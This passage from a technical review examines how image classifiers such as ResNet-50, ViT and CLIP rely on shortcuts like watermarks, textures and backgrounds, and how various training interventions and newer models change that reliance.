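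The 0.07-point difference is 35 images out of 50,000. Retraining the layer with a method unrelated to watermarks changed accuracy by 0.06 points, so the loss may be due to chance.

This result barely tests the prediction, because the validation cartons have no watermarks, so the network could not lose accuracy on them by ignoring watermarks. A few of the 35 errors could come from other classes, such as safes, whose validation images may have watermarks.

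Losing this shortcut would barely lower accuracy even on a test set that matched the training set better. If 43.8% of the 50 validation images of cartons had the watermark, as in the training set, 22 would have it. Adding the watermark to all 50 corrected 20 of ResNet-50's answers, so it would correct about 9 of those 22, which adds less than 0.02 points to overall accuracy. The experiment does show that a network can largely stop reacting to a known watermark without losing anything else of value.

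### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Training still rewards any cue that predicts the label, so a network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. To test this under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must tell "urban" cars such as sedans from "country" vehicles such as trucks. They pasted each car onto an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car's category 95% of the time.

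After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on images with the same proportions. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

Some methods need a label for the shortcut in every training image. One of them, group DRO, gives more weight to whichever group of images has the highest error. With labels only for the backgrounds, the accuracy drop from a misleading background shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels only for the objects, the object drop almost disappeared, but the background drop grew from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

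Methods that try to detect shortcuts automatically had a similar problem, because the network learns the cues at different times. After one pass through the training images, its answers mostly followed the background, but after two they followed it less and the object more. One such method, JTT, retrains a network with extra weight on images that an early version got wrong. It reduced the background loss but increased the object loss when the early version came from the first pass, and did the opposite when it came from the second.

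UrbanCars also contains the clearest example of the predicted drop. When the most thorough method had labels for both shortcuts, a misleading cue of either kind lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points, but accuracy on images with the training proportions fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. The best-classifier argument predicts a loss of about this size. The two cues agree in 90.5% of the images, and when they do, they are almost always right. A classifier that used the cues in those cases and otherwise used the car itself, with 89% accuracy, would score 90.25 + 0.89 × 9.5, or about 98.7%.

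The method itself may still account for part of the 8.6-point drop. Accuracy fell to 71.1% with another method that used both sets of labels, most likely because that method balances the groups by discarding images. The rarest group, in which both cues are misleading, makes up 0.25% of each class, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 1% of the data.

The evidence on ImageNet itself is weaker. Mixing in stylised images raised the Carton Gap from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images. Swapping backgrounds in the training images raised it by the same amount. Li and colleagues attribute the increases to the watermark, which stays visible or even stands out more after these changes. That is plausible, and training only on stylised images gave a Carton Gap of 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network.

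But three images could easily be chance. Nine of the eleven methods that weren't aimed at watermarks raised the gap, but all were compared with the same baseline of 30 points. That baseline may just be low, since the same ResNet-50 had a gap of 40 points before its last layer was retrained. UrbanCars is therefore much better evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

### The Last Layer Ensemble

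One response is to train against several shortcuts together. Li and colleagues found that the necessary alterations interfere with each other when a single last layer has to learn from all of them, so their Last Layer Ensemble keeps them apart:

1. Make altered copies of the training images, some with watermarks, some stylised and some with new backgrounds.
2. Train a separate last layer on each type of image, including the unaltered ones. All four layers receive the same features from the rest of the network.
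3. Train one more layer to recognise which alteration an image has.
4. For a new image, add up the class scores from the four layers, weighted by how likely each alteration is.

With $z_d(x)$ for the class scores from the layer trained on alteration $d$, the final scores are

$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

On a ResNet-50, this lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.39% to 76.25%. The accuracy drop shrank from 25.4 to 6.2 points on ImageNet-W and from 69.4 to 61.0 points on stylised images, and the Carton Gap shrank from 30 to 10 points. Replacing backgrounds from the object's own class with backgrounds from a random class lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 5.2 before. None of the measured shortcuts became stronger. The method also worked on a ViT-B/16, where ordinary accuracy went from 83.72% to 83.68% and the Carton Gap from 24 to 6 points.

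The weighting is essential. When Li and colleagues simply averaged the four layers, the Carton Gap was 36 points, higher than with ordinary retraining. But for an ordinary photograph, most of the weight should go to the layer trained on unaltered images, which can still use every shortcut it learned. The ensemble can keep its ordinary accuracy because it mostly switches to another classifier when it detects an alteration. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how accurate a network would be without shortcuts.

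UrbanCars is a better test because the whole network learned from the altered images. Accuracy was 96.7% on images with the training proportions, less than a percentage point below ordinary training, and about 91% when both cues were misleading. The network evidently learned enough about the cars themselves to rely much less on the other cues. Swapping backgrounds and objects also supplied new combinations to learn from, whereas the methods that used labels could only reweight or discard existing images.

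### Why invisible traces behaved differently

When Stojnić and colleagues made networks less sensitive to JPEG compression, the networks also became less sensitive to resizing and cameras. The researchers say this contradicts the results of Li and colleagues, but the two findings are probably compatible.

Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so a network that relies less on such detail will lose some information from all three. Watermarks, backgrounds and textures are largely separate sources of information, so a network that ignores one can still use the others. In UrbanCars, for example, the background and the object were designed to be independent within each type of car.

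The methods also differ. Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to finished networks and didn't train it to predict the ImageNet classes, so its training didn't reward replacing the lost cue with another. Li and colleagues retrained their networks to match the labels, which does reward finding a replacement. This can't be the whole explanation, because extra augmentations during normal training also reduced several traces together.

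Stojnić and colleagues looked for side effects only among invisible traces. A network that ignores fine detail could depend more on backgrounds or watermarks, and their measures would not detect this. Testing their corrected networks on ImageNet-W would help show whether this happens.

### Learning from human similarity judgements

Instead of suppressing a particular cue, researchers can also train a network to organise images more as people do. Fel and colleagues' harmonizer did this with maps of important regions, and accuracy didn't fall. In the published version of the Muttenthaler paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) use judgements of similarity. People see three pictures and pick the odd one out, and the training method, AligNet, passes on the pattern of their choices in four steps:

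1. Take a large vision-language encoder called SigLIP and adjust its representations with a linear transformation until its choices resemble people's. Its agreement with them rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. People disagree among themselves, so the highest possible value is about 66.7%.
2. Group the ImageNet images by their adjusted representations, and draw ten million sets of three, each with two images from one group and one from another.
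3. For each set, calculate how likely the adjusted encoder, called the teacher, is to choose each pair as the most similar.
4. Train another network, the student, to give the same probabilities.

The student minimises

$$\text{KL}\left(P_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}\right) + \lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The first term is a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$, so that training doesn't erase what the student had already learned.

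In an ordinary ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, they were close to other animals. This suggests that the student relies less on such cues, although the training does not specifically target watermarks or compression marks.

Ordinary accuracy appears to have risen. In the preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues report 77.6% for a ViT-B/16 after this training, against the survey's 75.7% for ordinary training. The two figures come from different experiments, and 75.7% is a weak baseline. In their own before-and-after comparison, which is more reliable, accuracy on the ImageNet validation images with corrected labels rose by an average of 1.5 points across several networks.

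Accuracy on the shifted tests mostly improved as well, rising by an average of 5.6 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, 1.8 points on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and 1.4 points on the renditions of ImageNet-R. The SigLIP students, however, became slightly less accurate on the last two. All the students did better on BREEDS, in which a network learns a category from some of its members, such as Dalmatians, and is tested on others, such as poodles.

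However, the teacher had learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so some of the gain could come from its wider knowledge rather than from people's judgements. The right comparison is with a student taught by the same encoder before its adjustment. On the odd-one-out task, a ViT-B taught this way agreed with people 47.5% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the original and 60.5% for the full method. The human judgements account for about half of the improvement in agreement, but may account for a different share of the improvement in accuracy. The judgements also concern what objects are rather than which features identify them, so a student can agree with people about similarity and still recognise some objects by a shortcut.

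This table compares the interventions. "Before" refers to the same model design with ordinary training, but the figures for adversarial training of the ResNet-50 and for similarity judgements combine results from separate experiments.

| Intervention | Cue removed or weakened | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Shifted-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | Non-robust features | 76.1% → 57.4% | Separation of hummingbirds and similar classes from their spurious cues (AUC): 0.85 → 0.63 |
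| Adversarial training, ViT-B/16 | Non-robust features | 75.7% → 73.4% | ImageNet-R: 32.8% → 50.7%; ImageNet-A: 11.3% → 8.8% |
| Stylised images only, ResNet-50 | Texture | 76.1% → 60.1% | Carton Gap: 40 → 52 points |
| Stylised images mixed in, last layer only | Texture | 76.39% → 75.94% | Loss on stylised images: 69.4 → 64.0 points; Carton Gap: 30 → 36 points |
| Random watermarks, last layer only | Watermark | 76.39% → 76.32% | Loss on ImageNet-W: 25.4 → 5.8 points |
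| Last Layer Ensemble, ResNet-50 | Watermark, texture and background | 76.39% → 76.25% | Loss on ImageNet-W: 25.4 → 6.2 points; Carton Gap: 30 → 10 points |
| Labels for both shortcuts, UrbanCars | Background and nearby object | 97.6% → 89.0% | Loss when both cues mislead: 69.2 points → none |
| Colour changes, blur and greyscale, ResNet-50 | Invisible traces | 78.2% → 77.3% | ImageNet-R: 34.5% → 37.7% |
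| Human similarity judgements, ViT-B/16 | No specific cue | 75.7% → 77.6% | ImageNet-R: 32.8% → 40.2%; ImageNet-A: 11.3% → 15.2% |

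## Whether newer and larger models rely less on shortcuts

Developers have raised ImageNet accuracy mostly by changing network designs, training methods and datasets, without trying to reduce reliance on shortcuts. These changes may have reduced it anyway. Checking this requires giving older and newer models the same test, which researchers have done for watermarks, textures and backgrounds, though few of the models date from after 2022.

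### Watermarks from ResNet-50 to ViT-H

Li and colleagues tested 32 models on ImageNet-W. The largest are transformers, which divide a picture into patches. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are three sizes of the same design, and the number after any slash in a model's name is the width of a patch in pixels.

Some of the models learned other tasks first. MAE models learn to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, and SWAG models learn to predict the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Developers then adapt these models to the ImageNet classes, either by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, or by training only a new last layer. CLIP doesn't need ImageNet training, because it picks the class name that best matches the picture.

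| Model | Training pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Loss on ImageNet-W (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | ImageNet | 80.9% | 14.1 | 32 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.7% | 6.2 | 34 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 83.7% | 4.6 | 24 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 |
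| SWAG, ViT-H/14, new last layer | Instagram, ImageNet | 85.7% | 4.9 | 8 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | Instagram, ImageNet | 88.5% | 3.1 | 18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million | 76.6% | 4.4 | 12 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 72.8% | 4.9 | 12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 77.9% | 3.6 | 16 |

The overall loss shrinks from 26.7 points in ResNet-50 to about 3 in the largest models. Li and colleagues used the same text for every model, enlarging it in proportion for models that take larger pictures. This text probably exaggerates the improvement, since ResNet-50 lost only 6.8 points on average with six other texts. If ViT-H still lost about 3 points with those other texts, the improvement would be under 4 points instead of more than 20.

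The watermark almost never makes the newer models label other objects as cartons. Across all the validation pictures, it raises the average probability of "carton" by 7.56 percentage points in ResNet-50 but by less than half a point in every ViT-H. On pictures of actual cartons, however, the watermark still corrects some of every ViT-H's answers. These models seem to use it mainly as supporting evidence when a picture already looks like a box.

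The Carton Gaps of the four ViT-H models range from 8 to 30 points, or 4 to 15 of the 50 carton pictures. The MAE model's gap of 30 points is only five pictures smaller than ResNet-50's 40, which is well within the margin of error. Averages over several models are steadier. Among the transformers, the eight trained only on ImageNet have an average Carton Gap of about 28 points, compared with 15.5 for the twelve trained on larger collections. All the models were tested on the same 50 pictures, so averaging doesn't remove the error from having so few.

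Li and colleagues tested four SWAG models with and without fine-tuning on ImageNet. In all four, the fine-tuned version lost about 2 points less accuracy overall under a watermark, but its Carton Gap was higher, by 6, 8, 10 and 14 points. One would expect this if the networks learn the carton shortcut from ImageNet's own watermarked cartons, and if fine-tuning also makes them better at recognising most other things under a watermark.

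CLIP never trained on those cartons, but it has a Carton Gap of 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the watermarked cartons in web collections such as LAION. The two ViT-L versions of CLIP have the same gap, but the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" on carton pictures by 13.8 percentage points in the LAION version and only 1.8 in the original. The original may therefore have learned a weaker link between the watermark and cartons, although one pair of models is limited evidence.

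A later benchmark, *SwordBench* (2026), also has a test called ImageNet-W, but its results aren't comparable with those from the original. It uses ten classes and overlays the name of a class, such as "church", instead of the Chinese characters. The researchers first trained classifiers on pictures marked with the name of the correct class, so the test measures a shortcut that this training introduced. Misleading names did more harm to CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captions, than to DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. *SwordBench* suggests that DINOv2 never learned to use text as a hint.

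### Texture, by two tests

The size of the improvement on texture depends on the test. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls on stylised images and on the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

| Model | Loss on stylised images (points) | Loss on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.0 | 56.0 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 62.3 | 33.2 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 62.2 | 9.4 |
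| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 59.5 | 5.6 |

The loss on ImageNet-R almost disappears in CLIP, while the loss on stylised images barely changes. This is most likely because the web has many drawings and pictures of toys but few photographs repainted by a style-transfer program, so ImageNet-R is hardly a shifted test for a model trained on web pictures. The MAE model was trained only on ImageNet, so its 23-point improvement on ImageNet-R is better evidence that the features themselves changed.

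CLIP's training data might also contain near-copies of the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing pictures from a LAION subset until the rest were no closer to each test set than ImageNet's training pictures are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures lost 6% of its accuracy on ImageNet-R and 11% on a set of sketches, which was the largest loss. Close matches therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage, though the remaining pictures may still include many drawings.

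### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, asked directly whether progress on ImageNet had come from using backgrounds. They cut out the objects in ImageNet pictures from nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set, each new background came from a picture of the same group, and in the other it came from a random group. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model depends on a matching background:

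$$\text{background gap} = \text{acc}(\text{same group}) - \text{acc}(\text{random group})$$

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the edges should not affect the gap. Another set had only backgrounds, with the object covered by repeated strips of its surroundings. The next table shows the results for five ImageNet models, from the least to the most accurate. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

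| Accuracy on ImageNet | Background only | Same-group background | Random background | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models extract more information from backgrounds but are misled by them less. The two trends are compatible because a model can learn more about both backgrounds and objects, and rely mainly on the object when the two suggest different classes. But the second trend is weak in this table. Of the two models with 77.2% and 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet, one has twice the background gap of the other.

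The trend also depends on measuring the change in percentage points rather than as a ratio. A random background raises the least accurate model's error rate from 30.3% to 43.9%, a factor of 1.45, and the most accurate model's from 14.6% to 22.4%, a factor of 1.53.

Li and colleagues used the same test on newer models. The background gap was 5.5 points for ResNet-50, 3.7 for the CLIP ViT-H, and 3.2 for both the MAE and the fine-tuned SWAG versions of ViT-H. But the SWAG ViT-B/16 with only a new last layer had a gap of 10.4 points, almost twice the 5.4 points of an ordinary ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning reduced SWAG's background gap in all three transformer sizes, although it increased the Carton Gap.

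Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. This almost eliminated its background gap, but the network was less accurate on the original pictures than one trained ordinarily. The ordinary network classified about 35% of those pictures correctly only with their own background. These results agree with the prediction that giving up a useful cue lowers accuracy, although people use backgrounds too.

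A newer benchmark grades the mismatch instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and random. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and pasted in objects from up to 918 classes. They defined the distance between the old and new classes from the last layers of ten ImageNet classifiers. If $u_i$ is the list of weights that a classifier uses for class $i$, the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

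$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The researchers put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, which included older convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. The drop from the most similar to the most distant pairings was about 9 to 19 points, and it persisted after they controlled for the object's size and position. Distances based on word meanings gave curves of a different shape, so the steady decline holds only for this visual distance. No people took the test, so some of the decline could also be normal for people.

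Given only the backgrounds, six representative models chose the correct class out of 1,000 for an average of 13.3% of pictures. Across the full set of models, the correct class was among the top five answers for up to about 40% of pictures. BEiT and ConvNeXt, two fairly recent designs, scored highest, while CLIP and the older convolutional networks scored lower. As in 2020, some of the stronger models get the most information from backgrounds.

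Bersch and colleagues also examined what each image patch contributes to ViT-B/16's answer. In some errors, many patches indicated the right object, and in 98.7% of these cases the right class was among the top five answers. They wrote a rule that sometimes switches to the second answer, depending on how closely its supporting patches cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising overall accuracy by 5.7 points. They tuned it on the same pictures, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Still, missing information about the object evidently doesn't explain all of the accuracy lost to strange backgrounds.

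### CLIP and animals in unusual places

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and Chen, 2024) used ordinary photographs because pasted objects never look quite natural. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals in common settings and of the same kinds of animal in plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models trained on either LAION or OpenAI's pictures were noticeably less accurate in the unusual settings, while models trained on ImageNet were less affected. Larger models and better training data reduced the drop in accuracy.

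This seems to conflict with the pasted backgrounds, where the original CLIP ViT-L had a gap of 3.7 points and an ImageNet-trained ViT-L had a gap of 6.5. The conflict may arise partly because CounterAnimal measures more than reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps above 5 points for every CLIP model in the original comparison. But for some of them, isolating the animal from its background left the gap almost unchanged, at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another, so backgrounds alone can't have caused those gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops largely to changes in viewpoint and in the animal's apparent size, and to confusion between similar classes.

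CLIP depends on backgrounds to some extent. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on images of birds pasted onto land or water. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. A related model called CLIPpy was less sensitive to the background, although it was trained on 12 million captioned images and CLIP on 400 million.

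### Shortcuts without labels

A model that learns without class labels can still learn to treat two pictures as similar because both have a watermark, though it can't learn that the watermark goes with the label "carton". Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cases with an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method divides the similarity between two pictures among pairs of features, one from each picture.

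One study examined CLIP and two self-supervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on 8 ImageNet classes of truck and 16 of fish. CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner, while the other two models responded to the trucks. In the fish pictures, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a simple classifier on each model's representations. When they added a logo to every truck picture, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they kept only fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. An ordinary network trained with labels was generally more stable on the same subsets, so the subsets weren't simply harder to classify.

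They blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP train without ImageNet's labels, but their training rewards other cues. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of one picture, and a person in the middle of the picture makes the crops easy to match. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which often repeat words or names visible in the picture.

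The same study found shortcuts outside ImageNet. A medical version of CLIP rated X-rays of Covid patients as similar because of text printed on them. A classifier built on it averaged 88.6% accuracy across the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the Covid-negative cases in the more varied of its two data sources. In a factory inspection task, a simple detector of faulty products relied partly on fine pixel detail. When a better resizing method removed this detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%.

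### Larger CLIP models and multimodal language models

*From What to How* (2025) compares several sizes of CLIP on the kind of test that Neuhaus and colleagues designed, in which a picture contains the cue but not the object. A program flagged suspicious features for the ImageNet classes, and people who inspected them found over 220 failure cases, including ambiguous class names such as "crane", text in the picture and spurious cues. The researchers added 50 of Neuhaus and colleagues' cues, then measured how well each model separated real members of a class from these misleading pictures.

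Larger CLIP models did better, but they were also better at separating a class from unrelated classes, so part of the improvement may be a general gain in recognition. CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers, but it did significantly worse when a class name was ambiguous or the picture contained text.

Multimodal language models answer written questions about pictures, so they need a different test. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) began with real questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. The researchers used people, models and generated pictures to find which errors came from a spurious cue, and identified 124 kinds of cue. Each kind has one realistic question and ten with generated pictures, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly.

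That score is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because the benchmark starts from GPT-4o's mistakes. Other models with similar training probably share many of them. Training on generated examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and accuracy also improved on kinds of cue that weren't in those examples, so the pictures contained enough information for many correct answers. These results don't show a trend, because it would be unfair to compare later models with GPT-4o on a benchmark that starts from GPT-4o's own failures. They also predate the models of 2026.

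### Better recognition or ImageNet's habits

Higher accuracy might also come from learning patterns specific to ImageNet. One way to check is to test models on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that Recht and co-workers published in 2019, because developers had not spent years tuning models to it. Li and colleagues report accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Difference (points) |
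|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.2% | 12.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 11.5 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | 78.5% | 8.4 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 81.1% | 7.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | 70.9% | 5.7 |

The MAE model was 10.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 15.3 points more accurate on ImageNetV2. If the gains had come from tuning to ImageNet's validation images, they should have been smaller on ImageNetV2. This rules out tuning as the explanation, but not shortcuts, which can still work on ImageNetV2.

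CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is within half a point of ResNet-50's, but its ImageNetV2 accuracy is 7.7 points higher. If the ImageNetV2 pictures were merely harder, the two models should lose about the same amount of accuracy on them. ResNet-50 apparently gets several points on ImageNet from knowledge specific to that dataset, which CLIP never had the chance to learn. Some of this knowledge may be shortcuts, and some may concern how the dataset uses its labels.

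In 2020, Beyer and colleagues tested how much models gain from matching ImageNet's labelling habits. They relabelled the validation images, giving an image several labels where more than one was correct. Recent models had improved considerably less on the new labels than on the original ones, so some of the progress on ImageNet up to then had come from matching the original labelling habits rather than from better recognition.

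Other comparisons also suggest that ImageNet-specific training has this effect. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), measures effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted tests beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. The less ImageNet data the developers used to adapt CLIP, the higher its effective robustness was.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly they show a spurious cue, then compared 89 models on the top and bottom pictures. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly when it was given a last layer trained on ImageNet, though the rest of the network stayed the same. The models also tended to struggle with the same classes. The drop in accuracy from the top to the bottom pictures of a class had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Shortcuts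 thus seem to depend heavily on the class and its pictures, and a new network design trained on the same pictures will learn many of the same shortcuts.

### Data, size and augmentation

More varied training data is the best-supported explanation for the smaller Carton Gaps. Among the transformers, those trained on data beyond ImageNet had about half the average gap of the others. The MAE models did not improve with size, with gaps of 24 points for ViT-B, 22 for ViT-L and 30 for ViT-H. In a large image collection, most pictures with Chinese text don't show cartons, so the text is a less reliable sign of one.

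The variety of training data seems to matter more than the quantity. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on between a quarter and four times their usual number of ImageNet pictures, overall accuracy improved with more data, but the background gap stayed almost the same. New data can also bring new shortcuts, such as CLIP's reliance on logos. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression.

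Model size has a smaller effect, mainly on other measures. From ViT-B to ViT-H, the MAE models' loss on ImageNet-W fell from 4.6 to 3.5 points and their background gap from 4.5 to 3.2. These models learned from the same images by the same method, so size is the likely cause. But their ordinary accuracy also rose by 3 points, and a better classifier usually loses fewer points under any disturbance.

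Neither explanation accounts for the largest single improvement on ImageNet-W. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points and ViT-B/32 lost 8.7, although both were trained only on ImageNet and are about equally accurate. ViT-B/32 is larger and has a different design, but the training method probably matters too. A ViT-B/16 trained with labels lost 6.7 points, while another of the same size trained with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, lost 16.0.

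Transformers trained only on ImageNet usually need strong augmentation, and augmentation also helped ResNet-50. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 trained with each of four common kinds. Their tables give inconsistent figures for three of these, but every version lost between 12 and 20 points on ImageNet-W, compared with 26.7 without them. Mixup, one of the four, blends pairs of training pictures in random proportions, so one often shows faintly through the other, a little like a transparent watermark. The Mixup version may simply have learned to cope with overlays, since its Carton Gap was still 38 points.

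CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, reduced the Carton Gap to 22 points but increased the background gap from 5.5 to 6.3. On a test of birds on land and water, it lowered accuracy in the hardest group from 73.9% to 47.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how CutMix assigns labels. If the pasted rectangle covers 30% of the picture, the class of the picture it came from gets 30% of the label, even if the rectangle contains only background.
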